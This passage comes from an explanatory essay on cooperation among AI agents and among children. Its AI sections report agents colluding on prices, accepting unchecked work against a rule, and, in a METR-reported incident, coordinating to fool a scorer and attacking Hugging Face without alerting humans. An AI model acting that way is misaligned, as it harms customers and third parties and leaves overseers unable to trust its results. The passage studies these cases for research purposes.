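Many of these collapses were probably bad for the king as well, so they support the argument less strongly than they seem to. Suppose the other three take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns $20, the pool recovers fully, and the king can do the same next round. If it takes all $75, it earns $25 once and ends the game. A selfish king that planned ahead would hold back until the last round and then take everything. In the runs that survived, the GPT-4o and o3 kings did something close to this, taking little at first and a large share at the end. Their restraint depended on there being later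 rounds, so it didn't protect the other players in the last one.

When agents know which round is the last, a partner can't respond to what they do in it, even if the two are equals. The models in Affonso's games differed in whether they still cooperated in that situation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that trust, as estimated from the agents' moves, rose as both sides made concessions and collapsed near the end. The same study varied how unequally two agents valued the outcome. When the gap was small, they kept treating each other as equals, but once it passed a certain size, they switched abruptly to selfish play. An agent that treats slightly weaker partners well could therefore still treat much weaker ones badly.

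### What could protect a weak partner

Through indirect reciprocity, third parties may respond on the weak partner's behalf. Suppose others learn of a share w of A's acts, and a share x of A's later partners hold a refusal against it. Helping B then pays when

d × w × x × b > c.

With the usual numbers, if half of A's acts become known, about three quarters of its partners must care about them and also count B as someone who deserves help. In the simulations by Smit and Santos, some norms let a majority keep the benefits of cooperation to itself, so reputation can fail to protect exactly those who need it.

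Institutions can supply the missing response more directly. If a regulator fines A 3 for refusing to help B, A does better by helping once the regulator catches more than one refusal in three. This works only while A is weaker than the regulator and can't hide from it, so the problem of unequal power shifts from A and B to A and the regulator. Kuipers, in *Trust and Cooperation*, notes that legal scholars credit most trustworthy behaviour to voluntary compliance with social norms rather than the threat of penalties. He argues that a decision-maker whose goals take no account of trust will deliberately exploit vulnerable partners, which makes everyone less willing to cooperate in future. That gives a society good reason to object to exploitation, but gives a selfish agent only a weak reason to avoid it, because the loss of trust is spread over everybody while the agent keeps the whole gain.

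The remaining possibility is a motive that doesn't depend on any return, such as a large enough weight on B's payoff. Such a motive might survive a change of setting, since some of what language models learned from moral rewards carried over to other simple games. However, partners can exploit it. An agent could limit the damage by reciprocating with partners who are able to respond and helping unconditionally only those who aren't. But partners would then gain by pretending to be helpless, so the agent would have to judge their power as carefully as their trustworthiness.

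## When does cooperation among AI agents harm people?

Agents sometimes harm others by cooperating with each other. Suppose each act of help in the donation game also lowers the payoff of an outsider, C, by 4. If A and B help each other, they still get 2 each per round, while C loses 8. The condition d × r × b > c doesn't include C's loss, so whatever teaches A and B to reciprocate works just as well when their cooperation harms C. Rewarding both agents with the sum of their payoffs doesn't protect C either, because the sum covers only A and B.

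Collusion is cooperation at the expense of people outside the arrangement, or against their instructions. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* defines it more narrowly, as "secretive cooperation that harms another party". But agents can collude without secrecy, and even without exchanging messages.

### Prices held up by punishment

Two shops that sell the same product are in something like a donation game. A shop that keeps its price high gives up customers it could have won by undercutting its rival, and the rival keeps them. If this costs the shop 1 and is worth 3 to the rival, each shop gains 2 when both keep prices high. Their customers pay the higher prices, and depend on the shops undercutting each other to get lower ones.

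*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) studied Q-learners that set prices in a simulated market, usually with two firms. The algorithms started with no knowledge of the market, could not communicate and were not told to collude. They typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. This is a forgiving kind of reciprocity, and it gives each firm a selfish reason not to undercut.

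High prices alone don't show that algorithms are colluding. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which Q-learners with no memory of past moves kept prices even higher than those with a memory. Without memory, an algorithm can't punish a rival's past moves, so those learners had probably just failed to find their best strategy. A firm would soon replace a program that loses money by mistake, but it has no such reason to replace one that colludes successfully.

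The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions to settle, though prices began to rise much earlier. Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew, but was still substantial with three or four. Collusion may also depend on the algorithms having trained with each other. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that a 2022 paper by Eschenbaum and colleagues found that Q-learners stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each policy fits the rival it trained with.

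There is also some evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations that had a single local competitor. Margins went up where both competitors had started using pricing software, but not where just one of the two had. This pattern is expected if the software raises prices by responding to a rival that also responds. But the review also cites 2023 work in which prices rose for all sellers when only some had faster pricing technology, so mutual punishment can't be the only way algorithms raise prices.

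Language models can collude as well. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Cahyono describes a study by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents built on these models charged more than the competitive price, though nobody intended them to. Innocuous phrases in the prompt changed how far prices rose. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that in other simulated markets, firms run by language models divided up the products between them, even without communicating directly.

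*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a pricing model to predict that collusion is harder to sustain when one seller is less patient than the other. The donation game gives the same result, since a seller whose d is below one third gains by undercutting even a tit-for-tat partner, and one such seller is enough to end the collusion.

None of these pricing agents had to consider whether they were doing anything wrong. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents secret tools for colluding in a bluffing game and in a version of Cleanup, and described the tools as unfair and harmful to others. The agents still used them when this gave them an advantage.

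### A rule that agents stop following

People who deploy AI agents increasingly have one agent check another's work, which is useful only if the checker will reject bad work. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Xinrui Shi and Diyi Yang of Stanford and Yanzhe Zhang of Georgia Tech tested this with pairs of agents that worked together for ten episodes. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita describes the set-up in *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*. In each episode, both agents did a task, such as testing Python code or querying a database, then exchanged messages and either accepted or rejected each other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete work log. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters and the agents could send only 1,000 per episode, so they could obey the rule only by rejecting everything.

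The reward, however, encouraged agents to break the rule by accepting a partner's work unseen, and this incentive grew with the partner's competence. The pair earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work. If a partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unseen earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by another group, put p at about 0.87 for the model it studied, so accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3.

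Across ten models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, both agents accepted unchecked work at least once in about 94% of runs. They did so in 66% of all episodes, and it became the norm in 79% of runs. How the practice started depended on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually agreed to it openly. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent typically took the risk first and the other followed. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly arrived at it independently, without discussion. Claude Opus 4.6 also came closest to tit-for-tat in Affonso's games, so reciprocating well evidently doesn't make a model check work strictly.

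"Collusion" is a slightly misleading word for some of this behavior. Accepting raises each agent's expected reward whatever its partner decides, so the agents face no social dilemma and don't need to trust each other. Two agents that break the same rule for the same reason will seem to be colluding even if they never agreed on anything. The person who wrote the rule is harmed equally whether or not they agreed, because at p = 0.87 about one in eight approvals is wrong and nobody has checked any of them.

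When the researchers rewarded acceptance itself instead of accurate verdicts, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero, according to Rzeczpospolita. So the agents weren't simply chasing points. They seem to have needed a reason to think that accepting served the purpose of the task. Luo and colleagues found something similar in the private notes that agents wrote after each episode. Of 100 Qwen agents, 98 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted next time in 64% of cases, compared with 11% after other notes.

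### What ends it

Erasing the agents' memory eliminated the behaviour in the original experiment. Cahyono tested other remedies by saving each pair's history once the pair had accepted unchecked work twice, then continuing from that point with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents accepted unchecked work afterwards, for 15 pairs of each model.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
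|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| **Agents told that rewards have stopped** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **10-point penalty, unexplained** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **10-point penalty, with a message naming the violation** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **One agent replaced, rewards continue** | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| **One agent replaced, rewards stop** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Both memories erased, rewards stop** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

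Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion, but it continued after the reward stopped. The penalty row is the most surprising. The agents mostly kept accepting, at least for the four episodes that Cahyono ran, even though the penalty makes accepting worth 10p − 10 points, which is less than rejecting earns unless the partner is always right.

After one agent was replaced, there were no joint violations because the newcomer followed the rule. But the old agent kept accepting unchecked work in 56 to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. An operator who counted only joint violations would think the problem was solved.

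The best remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Once the agents could send complete logs, the former colluders read them and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Their earlier collusion therefore looks more like a way around a bad rule than a tendency to conspire, though a workaround should have ended when the reward did. Cahyono tested only one kind of task, and an operator outside the laboratory may not know which rule is causing the collusion.

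Luo and colleagues kept the rule, the feedback and the memory unchanged and trained the agents. During training, an agent gained 1 point for a correct verdict based on the full log and lost 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it got 0 for rejecting the work and lost 1 for accepting it, even if the work turned out to be fine. On task sequences not used in training, collusion by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, with no detectable loss in its own work. The model still accepted work when the log arrived, so it hadn't just learned to refuse. It also avoided colluding with an untrained partner that kept accepting everything. The main limitation is that few instructions are as easy to verify as this one, since a program could check whether the log had arrived.

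### The agents that helped one another in July 2026

The agents in these experiments broke a rule designed to be unworkable. In July 2026, agents colluded on a much larger scale in tests that OpenAI had meant them to take separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they worked together on ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

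Much of the mutual help needs no special explanation, because any general way of fooling the scorer would have benefited every agent, and sharing a discovery took very little effort. METR also found a few outright trades, in which one agent offered another the same help it was asking for.

It's harder to explain why some agents ran experiments for the group that could make them fail their own tasks. Many were near the end of their run, so d was close to 0 and nobody could return the favour. But some may have had little to lose. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left, and told at least one that its score was already beyond saving. If an agent believes that, c is also close to 0, and even slight concern for the others is enough to make it help. Another agent dropped a planned experiment because the risk to its own task seemed too high for what the group would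 learn. METR relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts and warns that the AI-written summaries may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) gives three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, who stresses that they are hypotheses:

- **Compliance.** Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, so an agent may give in when others keep asking. One agent doubted whether to give up its remaining time, and did so after repeated urging.
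- **Imitation of human text.** Models have read countless accounts of solidarity and self-sacrifice and may reproduce the pattern when they find themselves in a group.
- **Group rewards.** Training that rewards agents for a shared result can favour sacrificing one agent for the rest.

The evidence doesn't settle which of the three explanations is right, and they could all be. Compliance doesn't easily explain why some agents volunteered. Imitation may be too weak by itself, since Piche and colleagues found that training on an agent's own score removed the restraint that small models had learned from text. On group rewards, a researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this. Testing the same model before and after its training with other agents, with and without pressure from its peers, could separate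 the explanations.

### Who reports a partner?

*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) points out that some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack, but METR found none that tried to alert a human. The paper contrasts this with a Google DeepMind experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, in which 100 agents worked together on proofs of mathematical conjectures. Some agents submitted fraudulent proofs, and others complained about them. The complaints had no effect because nobody was monitoring the channel during the run and the agents had no tool for removing a fraudulent proof.

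How the collective gave credit may explain part of the difference. It credited the first proof that the automated checker accepted, and the conjecture then left the pool. A fraudulent proof therefore took an opportunity away from every honest agent. In the July incident, however, a successful cheat would have helped everyone who might have reported it. So the complaints don't prove that the mathematical agents cared more about honesty, but they show that agents in a group won't always cover for one another.

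Rewarding a whole team for finished tasks gives each agent a direct reason not to report unsafe ones, because an agent whose report stops a task loses its own share of the reward. Fines for silence can make reporting the better policy without teaching agents to report. Suppose four copies of one agent share a policy but decide independently. They watch an unsafe task worth 1 to the team, any of them can stop it, and each expects to lose 0.375 in fines by staying silent.

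| Chance that each agent stays silent | Chance that the task is completed | Expected fines | Team's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 100% | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| **90%** | 66% | 1.35 | −0.69 |
| **72%** | 27% | 1.08 | −0.81 |
| **0%** | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Reporting every time is best, but a silent team that starts to report occasionally does worse because it often loses the task and still pays most of the fines. Training in small steps pushes the team back to silence unless it already stays silent less than about 72% of the time. Total fines above 4 would prevent this, but that is four times the amount needed to make reporting optimal.

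Casheekar and Tangirala also tried using separate networks for agents that watch the same task. In simulations with small networks, this cut completed unsafe tasks by 34 percentage points compared with grouping agents without regard to who watched what. But only 9 of 48 runs both nearly eliminated unsafe tasks and kept most of the legitimate ones. Having many copies of one model watch each other may therefore be a poor safeguard, even if each copy could learn to report.

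### Whom to help, with what, and with whose consent

Reciprocity doesn't prevent collusion, because colluders also return each other's favours. Reputation can make the problem worse, because under Stern Judging, colluders would label an honest dissenter bad for refusing to help them. Agents can also learn to enforce a harmful rule as readily as a useful one, as in the berry experiments.

A broader concern for others would help if it included the people who would be harmed. For example, the agent that counts half of its partner's payoff would refuse to help its partner if it also counted half of C's loss of 4, because helping would then be worth −1.5 to it instead of 0.5. But someone has to tell the agent that C exists and what C could lose. A pricing algorithm's reward includes the firm's profit, but customers count in it only as a source of revenue.

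Whether an act is collusion or ordinary teamwork can depend on consent. When Cahyono changed the rule so that a partner's summary was enough, agents that had mostly rejected each other's work accepted it in 88 of their first 90 verdicts under the new rule. The colluders had done the same thing without permission. An agent therefore has to learn whose permission it needs, and to ask for it when it can't follow a rule, instead of deciding privately that the rule no longer applies. The training by Luo and colleagues is a small step in this direction, since the trained model responded to a missing log by planning how to get it.

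Cooperation among agents can harm other people even when the agents' owners consent to it. The owners of two pricing algorithms may be happy with high prices, and an agent that serves its owner faithfully will keep them high. Customers need one of the agents to defect. Cahyono cites a 2025 result by Collina and colleagues that a single seller can break algorithmic collusion if it uses a learning rule that does about as well, over time, as the best fixed choice. A test that measured only how often agents cooperate would give that seller a low score.

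## How do children learn to trust, cooperate and reciprocate?

Children also have to learn whom to help, whom to rely on and whose rules count. Psychologists study this with staged situations in which an adult drops a pen, a classmate shares a sticker or keeps it, or a stranger promises a second marshmallow. Children seem to start cooperating several years earlier in some studies than in others, partly because some tasks require a child to take a few steps, while others require giving up something the child wants to keep.

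### Do infants prefer helpers?

Babies may judge how others behave before they are old enough to help anyone. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a puppet that tried and failed to climb a steep hill. One character then bumped the climber up the hill, and another bumped it down. Hamlin's *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) reports that all twelve 6-month-olds and 14 of the sixteen 10-month-olds reached for the helper. The infants had only watched, so the researchers concluded that they judged the characters by how they treated someone else. Indirect reciprocity depends on the same kind of judgement.

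Other researchers objected that the climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants may have liked whichever character they saw with the bouncing. Hamlin responded by testing bouncing against a social cue, the direction of the climber's gaze, and argued that infants prefer the helper when the climber looks towards its goal.

Replications have been a bigger problem for the claim. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, showed animated videos to 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, after detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and half reached for the helper. The ManyBabies consortium, a network of infant laboratories, then ran a much larger test, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). It included 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months from 37 laboratories, and 49% chose the helper.

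The large study deserves more weight, but luck is a poor explanation for the original result. If infants chose at random, 26 or more out of 28 would pick the helper in only about one in 660,000 experiments. Something else probably differed between the studies, such as the puppets, how experimenters ran the sessions, or the rules for excluding infants.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors* (2026) did find a preference for helpers, using a scene with a ball instead of a hill and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be the more sensitive measure, but it is harder to interpret because people look longer at things for many reasons besides liking them. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds and how to study them* (2026), an overview of the consortium's work, concludes that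 current methods have limits that larger samples can't overcome. For now, the evidence that infants prefer helpers in their first year is too uncertain to rely on.

### Helping in the second year

The evidence that toddlers help is much stronger. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006), 24 infants aged 18 months watched a man they had just met run into ten different problems. Each problem had a control version in which much the same thing happened but the man didn't need help.

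| Kind of problem | Help needed | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **Out of reach** | He drops a marker and reaches for it in vain | He throws the marker down on purpose |
| **Obstacle** | He bumps into closed cabinet doors while trying to put magazines inside | He bumps into the doors while lifting magazines onto the cabinet |
| **Wrong result** | A book slips off the stack he is building | He puts the book beside the stack |
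| **Wrong method** | He drops a spoon into a box and reaches through a small hole, unaware of a flap at the side | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose |

Each infant saw five problems in the version where the man needed help and the other five in the control version. In six of the ten tasks, including at least one of each kind, infants performed the helpful action significantly more often when the man needed it. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. They helped after about five seconds on average, and 84% of the helpful acts came in the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child or mentioned his problem. He never rewarded or thanked them.

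Three young chimpanzees raised by people also fetched objects that a familiar caretaker was reaching for, though they didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem. A person's goal is probably easiest to recognise when they are reaching for something, so the chimpanzees may have been willing to help in the other tasks but not understood what the caretaker needed.

The controls rule out that infants merely like picking things up, but they don't establish that infants care about the man's need. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* points out that the man in the control version had also lost interest in the object, so infants may be responding to his interest in it rather than his need for it. The paper reports that preschoolers selectively help others in need but infants do not. Some researchers suspect that toddlers help because they enjoy joining in or because they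 comply with requests. Compliance doesn't easily explain help given before anyone asks, but enjoyment remains a reasonable explanation.

*The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (2024) lists similar results on early helping from Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, with some variation in how often infants helped. What counts as help also varies. According to *A construct divided*, a review of research on helping, sharing and comforting, Peruvian and Indian mothers described toddlers who helped with household tasks. Canadian children also did things for themselves, such as dressing and putting away toys.

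All of this help required little effort or sacrifice. Picking up a marker took a toddler a few steps, and the toddler had no use for the marker. But in the donation game, the helper gives up a payoff of 1 that it could have kept.

### What a reward does to helping

Warneken and Tomasello, in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), tested whether toddlers help because adults have rewarded them for it, in which case more rewards should produce more help. An adult at a desk kept dropping things, and each of 36 German children handed them back five times. Twelve children got a toy cube each time, which they could drop into a machine that jingled. Another twelve got thanks and praise, and for the last twelve the adult took the object without a word.

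The adult then dropped things nine more times and gave none of the children anything. To help, the children now had to leave a toy that lit up and played music.

| Earlier response to helping | Later trials in which children helped |
|---|---|
| **Toy cube** | 53% |
| **Praise** | 81% |
| **Nothing** | 89% |

The children who had received cubes helped significantly less than either of the other groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. People who are rewarded for an activity they already enjoy may come to treat it as a way to earn the reward, and lose interest when the reward stops.

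A simpler explanation is that the children given cubes noticed that the adult had stopped giving them and responded to the change. The other groups had never received cubes, so they saw no such change. Both explanations predict that a child who has received material rewards helps less once they end, but they differ on whether the original motive has weakened or the child is just disappointed. Testing the children again some weeks later, with a new adult, could help distinguish the two.

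The result also applies only to children who were already willing to help. Another 18 children never left their parent's side, never helped, or helped too rarely to continue in the study. Warneken and Tomasello note that rewards might be useful for such children. Even in the cube group, only two of the twelve stopped helping altogether.

The effect has also appeared when generosity requires a greater sacrifice. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) let 96 children even out unfair divisions by giving up part of their own share. Children who had previously received a material reward for sharing equally were less willing to do so than those who had received praise or nothing.

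### Whom to believe and whom to wait for

By three or four, children no longer treat all adults as equally dependable. Koenig, Harris and their colleagues developed the standard test, in which a child hears two adults name familiar objects. One adult is always right, while the other might call a shoe a ball. Both then give different names to an object the child has never seen. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, a philosophical paper that discusses the original experiment, reports that 3- and 4-year-olds could identify the unreliable adult above chance, and that many accepted the new name from the reliable one. The children may have reasoned that the unreliable adult was a bad source, or they may just have associated that adult with mistakes. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the ability as robust from the age of four.

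As children grow, they get better at choosing which clues to use when deciding whom to believe. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014), 96 children aged four and five chose between a confident speaker and a hesitant one. At both ages, they preferred the confident speaker. When the confident speaker had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, five-year-olds were more likely than four-year-olds to choose the hesitant speaker.

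Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, found that when children have no record of a speaker's accuracy, they go by how much the speaker tells them. Among 225 children aged 4 to 11, even the youngest preferred someone who said "a dibleur is a bird" to someone who said "a dibleur is a dibleur". This preference is risky, because a confident liar can also tell them a lot, but the children dropped it when the more informative speaker was clearly wrong.

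A child who believes the wrong name for an object loses almost nothing. A child who waits for a promised treat risks more, so waiting is closer to trust in the sense of making oneself vulnerable. In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait alone with it for up to 15 minutes and get a second. Waiting makes sense only if the adult will really come back with another marshmallow, though psychologists long used the waiting time to measure self-control.

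Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) varied how reliable an adult was before children took the marshmallow test. They had 28 children between three and five do an art project, and an adult promised to fetch better crayons and later better stickers. The adult brought them for half of the children and returned with only an apology for the other half. In the marshmallow test, children with the reliable adult waited about 12 minutes on average and the others about 3. Nine of the 14 children in the first group lasted the full 15 minutes, compared with one of 14 in the second.

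*Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* found a smaller difference in a later experiment with 3- and 4-year-olds. Children waited 12.2 minutes in the baseline condition and 8.9 minutes after an adult had broken commitments. A third group, who saw the adult break commitments but with a good outcome, waited 6.6 minutes. These children seem to have taken the broken commitments themselves as evidence about the adult. They had less to be disappointed about, so disappointment can't be the whole explanation for the shorter waits.

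Both experiments show how children respond to a few minutes with a particular adult. They don't show that children from unreliable homes grow up less trusting, although many people have drawn that conclusion from the marshmallow results.

### When giving depends on what one received

Toddlers seem to help others whether or not they have been helped themselves. In *The emergence of contingent reciprocity in young children*, Warneken and Tomasello (2013) gave 2- and 3-year-olds the chance to help a partner, or share with one, who either had or hadn't done the same for them. At both ages, children helped about as much whether or not the partner had helped them. Three-year-olds shared more with a partner who had shared with them, but 2-year-olds did not. Warneken and Tomasello conclude that children begin to help spontaneously and that reciprocity shapes their behaviour only later.

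House, Henrich and colleagues (2013), in *The development of contingent reciprocity in children*, used a game with repeated turns to study how reciprocity changes with age. They paired 80 American children aged 3 to 7.5 with a classmate of about the same age. The two took turns choosing between a card that gave each of them a token and a card that gave only the chooser a token. Each token was worth a sticker. The chooser got one token either way, so they lost nothing by being generous.

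Across all ages, children chose the generous card 63% of the time after their partner had been generous and 45% of the time after the partner had not. The 3- and 4-year-olds hardly distinguished between the two cases, while children aged five and over chose it 70% of the time after generosity and 40% after selfishness. Older children were no more generous overall, but their choices depended more on how their partner had behaved. According to the statistical model, children usually return generosity by about age four and a half and selfishness by about five and a half.

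The older children's figures correspond to a responsiveness, r, of about 0.30. In the donation game at d = 0.9, that would be just short of the 0.37 needed for helping them to benefit the helper. In the sticker game, the helper gives up nothing, so any positive r is enough. The game is therefore a clean test of whether children notice and match what a partner does, but it doesn't measure how much they would give up to return a favour.

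House and colleagues found no sign that children became selfish as the game went on. In the last round, they returned generosity 81% of the time. The researchers hadn't told most of the children when the game would end, so this result isn't comparable with a last round that players know is the last. Friends were more generous to each other but no more reciprocal. The same is true of adults, who tend not to keep track of favors with close friends.

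Earlier studies reviewed by House and colleagues disagree about the age at which children start to reciprocate, partly because adults interfered. In one experiment with children of about two and a half, the second child almost always shared a toy only if the first had done so. But a parent had told the first child to share, so the second may have been following the adult's instruction. Children between 6 and 11 were less likely to return help if they knew that an experimenter had told their partner to give it, so by that age they evidently care why someone helped them.

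Five-year-olds can also give because they expect something in return. *Five-Year-Old Preschoolers' Sharing is Influenced by Anticipated Reciprocation* reports that they shared more when the partner would have a chance to give something back, and more still when the partner had something they wanted. A self-interested player in the repeated donation game makes the same calculation, though some of the children may have been repaying in advance a gift they expected to receive.

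Returning favours can conflict with other rules. In *Children Cheat to Return a Favor* (2025), children as young as five sometimes broke a rule they otherwise approved of in order to help someone who had helped them.

A large experiment suggests that reciprocity alone does little to increase cooperation among young children. In *The roots of cooperation*, Bašić, Bindra and colleagues (2021) had 929 children aged 3 to 6 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to compare direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity and punishment by a third party. Punishment greatly increased cooperation. The children did respond to how others had behaved, but children who match each other's moves will match defections too, and the chance to reciprocate did not raise cooperation overall.

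### Objecting to unequal shares

Children object to getting less than someone else long before they object to getting more. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) puts the first objection at about age four and the second at about age eight. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion formula gives these two dislikes separate weights.

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested how children respond to unequal splits of food, using 866 pairs aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept the split or reject it, which left both with nothing. In all seven societies, children came to reject splits that gave them less than their partner. Older children also rejected splits that gave them more, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda.

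A child gives up more by refusing the larger share than by refusing the smaller one. When sweets are split four to one, a child who rejects the smaller share loses one sweet and takes four from the partner, while a child who rejects the larger share loses four. Part of the delay in refusing larger shares may therefore reflect the greater loss rather than a missing sense of fairness.

A Finnish study gives this some support. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) let 120 children aged 4 to 8 choose between keeping a spare item and throwing it away. Five-year-olds already threw it away, earlier than in most previous work. The researchers found no sign that the children did this to favour relatives or to get something in return.

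The difference between the societies is harder to explain by what children gave up when they refused an offer, since the offers were alike everywhere. It suggests that children learn from the people around them whether having more than others is a problem, though Blake and colleagues did not measure which local practice is responsible.

### Copying what adults do

Children may learn to trust, cooperate and reciprocate without being taught directly. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, argued that people learn much of their behaviour by watching others, without having to try it and be rewarded for it. In his best-known experiment, published in 1961 with Dorothea and Sheila Ross, some of the 72 children, aged three to five, watched an adult punch and hammer an inflatable doll, and later copied the adult's particular blows and phrases.

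In a 1965 follow-up, children who saw the adult punished copied the behaviour less than those who saw the adult rewarded. When the experimenter then offered all the children treats for showing what they had seen, the difference disappeared. The children had learned the behaviour equally well, and the consequences they saw affected only whether they copied it.

Bandura's social learning theory divides learning by observation into four steps. The child must pay attention to what someone does, remember it, be able to do it, and have a reason to do it. The reason may be an expected reward, a reward the child has seen someone else get, or the child's own standards. The review *Prosocial Norms as a Positive Youth Development Construct* applies the theory to helping and names family, peers and school as the main influences.

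J. Philippe Rushton (1975) tested whether what adults do or what they say has more influence on children's generosity. In his experiment, 140 children aged 7 to 11 watched an adult either share tokens or keep them. The adult also spoke in favour of giving, in favour of keeping, or about neither. The children then won tokens in a game and could give some to a poor child. They gave much more after seeing a generous adult than after seeing a selfish one, while the adult's words made little difference at the time. The adult's example still had an effect two months later.

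Children were still following the example after two months, so they probably weren't just mimicking it. But a child who sees an adult keep all the tokens could conclude either that selfishness is good or only that nobody minds it.

### Local norms in middle childhood

Children grow to resemble their society and not just the particular adults they watch, so example alone does not fully explain how they learn. House and colleagues returned to this question in a 2020 study of eight societies. Adults and children chose between an equal division and one that gave them more, and the researchers asked adults which choice was right. Adults' generosity varied between societies in line with what people there judged to be right.

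Young children behaved much alike across the eight societies. Differences between societies grew in middle childhood, roughly from six to eleven. At about the same time, children in all eight societies became more responsive to an adult telling them which choice was right. House and colleagues infer that children in these societies develop a similar readiness to follow norms, and come to behave differently because the norms differ.

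Children can also pick up a norm quickly. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms inferred from brief exposure* (2025) reports that children placed among unfamiliar people adjusted their behavior to how generous those people were. It also describes earlier research on the Hadza, hunter-gatherers who often move between camps. Some camps kept contributing more to a common good than others, even though their members kept changing. If people had fixed habits, this mixing should have evened out the differences.

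Reciprocity seems to develop in quite different places. *Diverse ontogenies of reciprocal and prosocial behavior* studied children aged 3 to 16 in Fiji and the United States who took turns dividing food. It found that reciprocity emerged in all three populations, including rural Fijian villages.

### "What if everybody did that?"

A norm guides children only in the cases it covers. People judge new cases partly by imagining what would happen if everyone did the same, which philosophers call universalisation and associate with Immanuel Kant. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine et al., 2020) tested whether adults and children reason this way.

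They used what *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review, calls threshold problems. People fish in a lake, and one of them considers using a new, more effective hook. A few of these hooks do no harm, but if enough people use them, the fish population collapses. Suppose 20 people fish there, the lake can sustain five of the new hooks, and only one person actually starts using one. The fish are safe whether or not others want the hook too, and no rule forbids it. Under universalisation, using the hook is acceptable if only two other people would want to use it, but wrong if all 20 would.

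Levine and colleagues' model rates an action by how much better or worse things would be if everyone interested in doing it felt free to. Across five studies, adults' and children's judgements followed this pattern in ways that theories based on actual outcomes or existing rules could not explain. The children's results are notable because a common view in psychology is that young children cannot universalise in this way.

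Universalisation applies directly to social dilemmas. Each person can correctly say that their one hook makes no difference to the fish, but the fish would run out if everyone used one. However, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge someone else's conduct, and a child who can see why taking the hook is wrong might still take it.

### Dispositions, experience and norms

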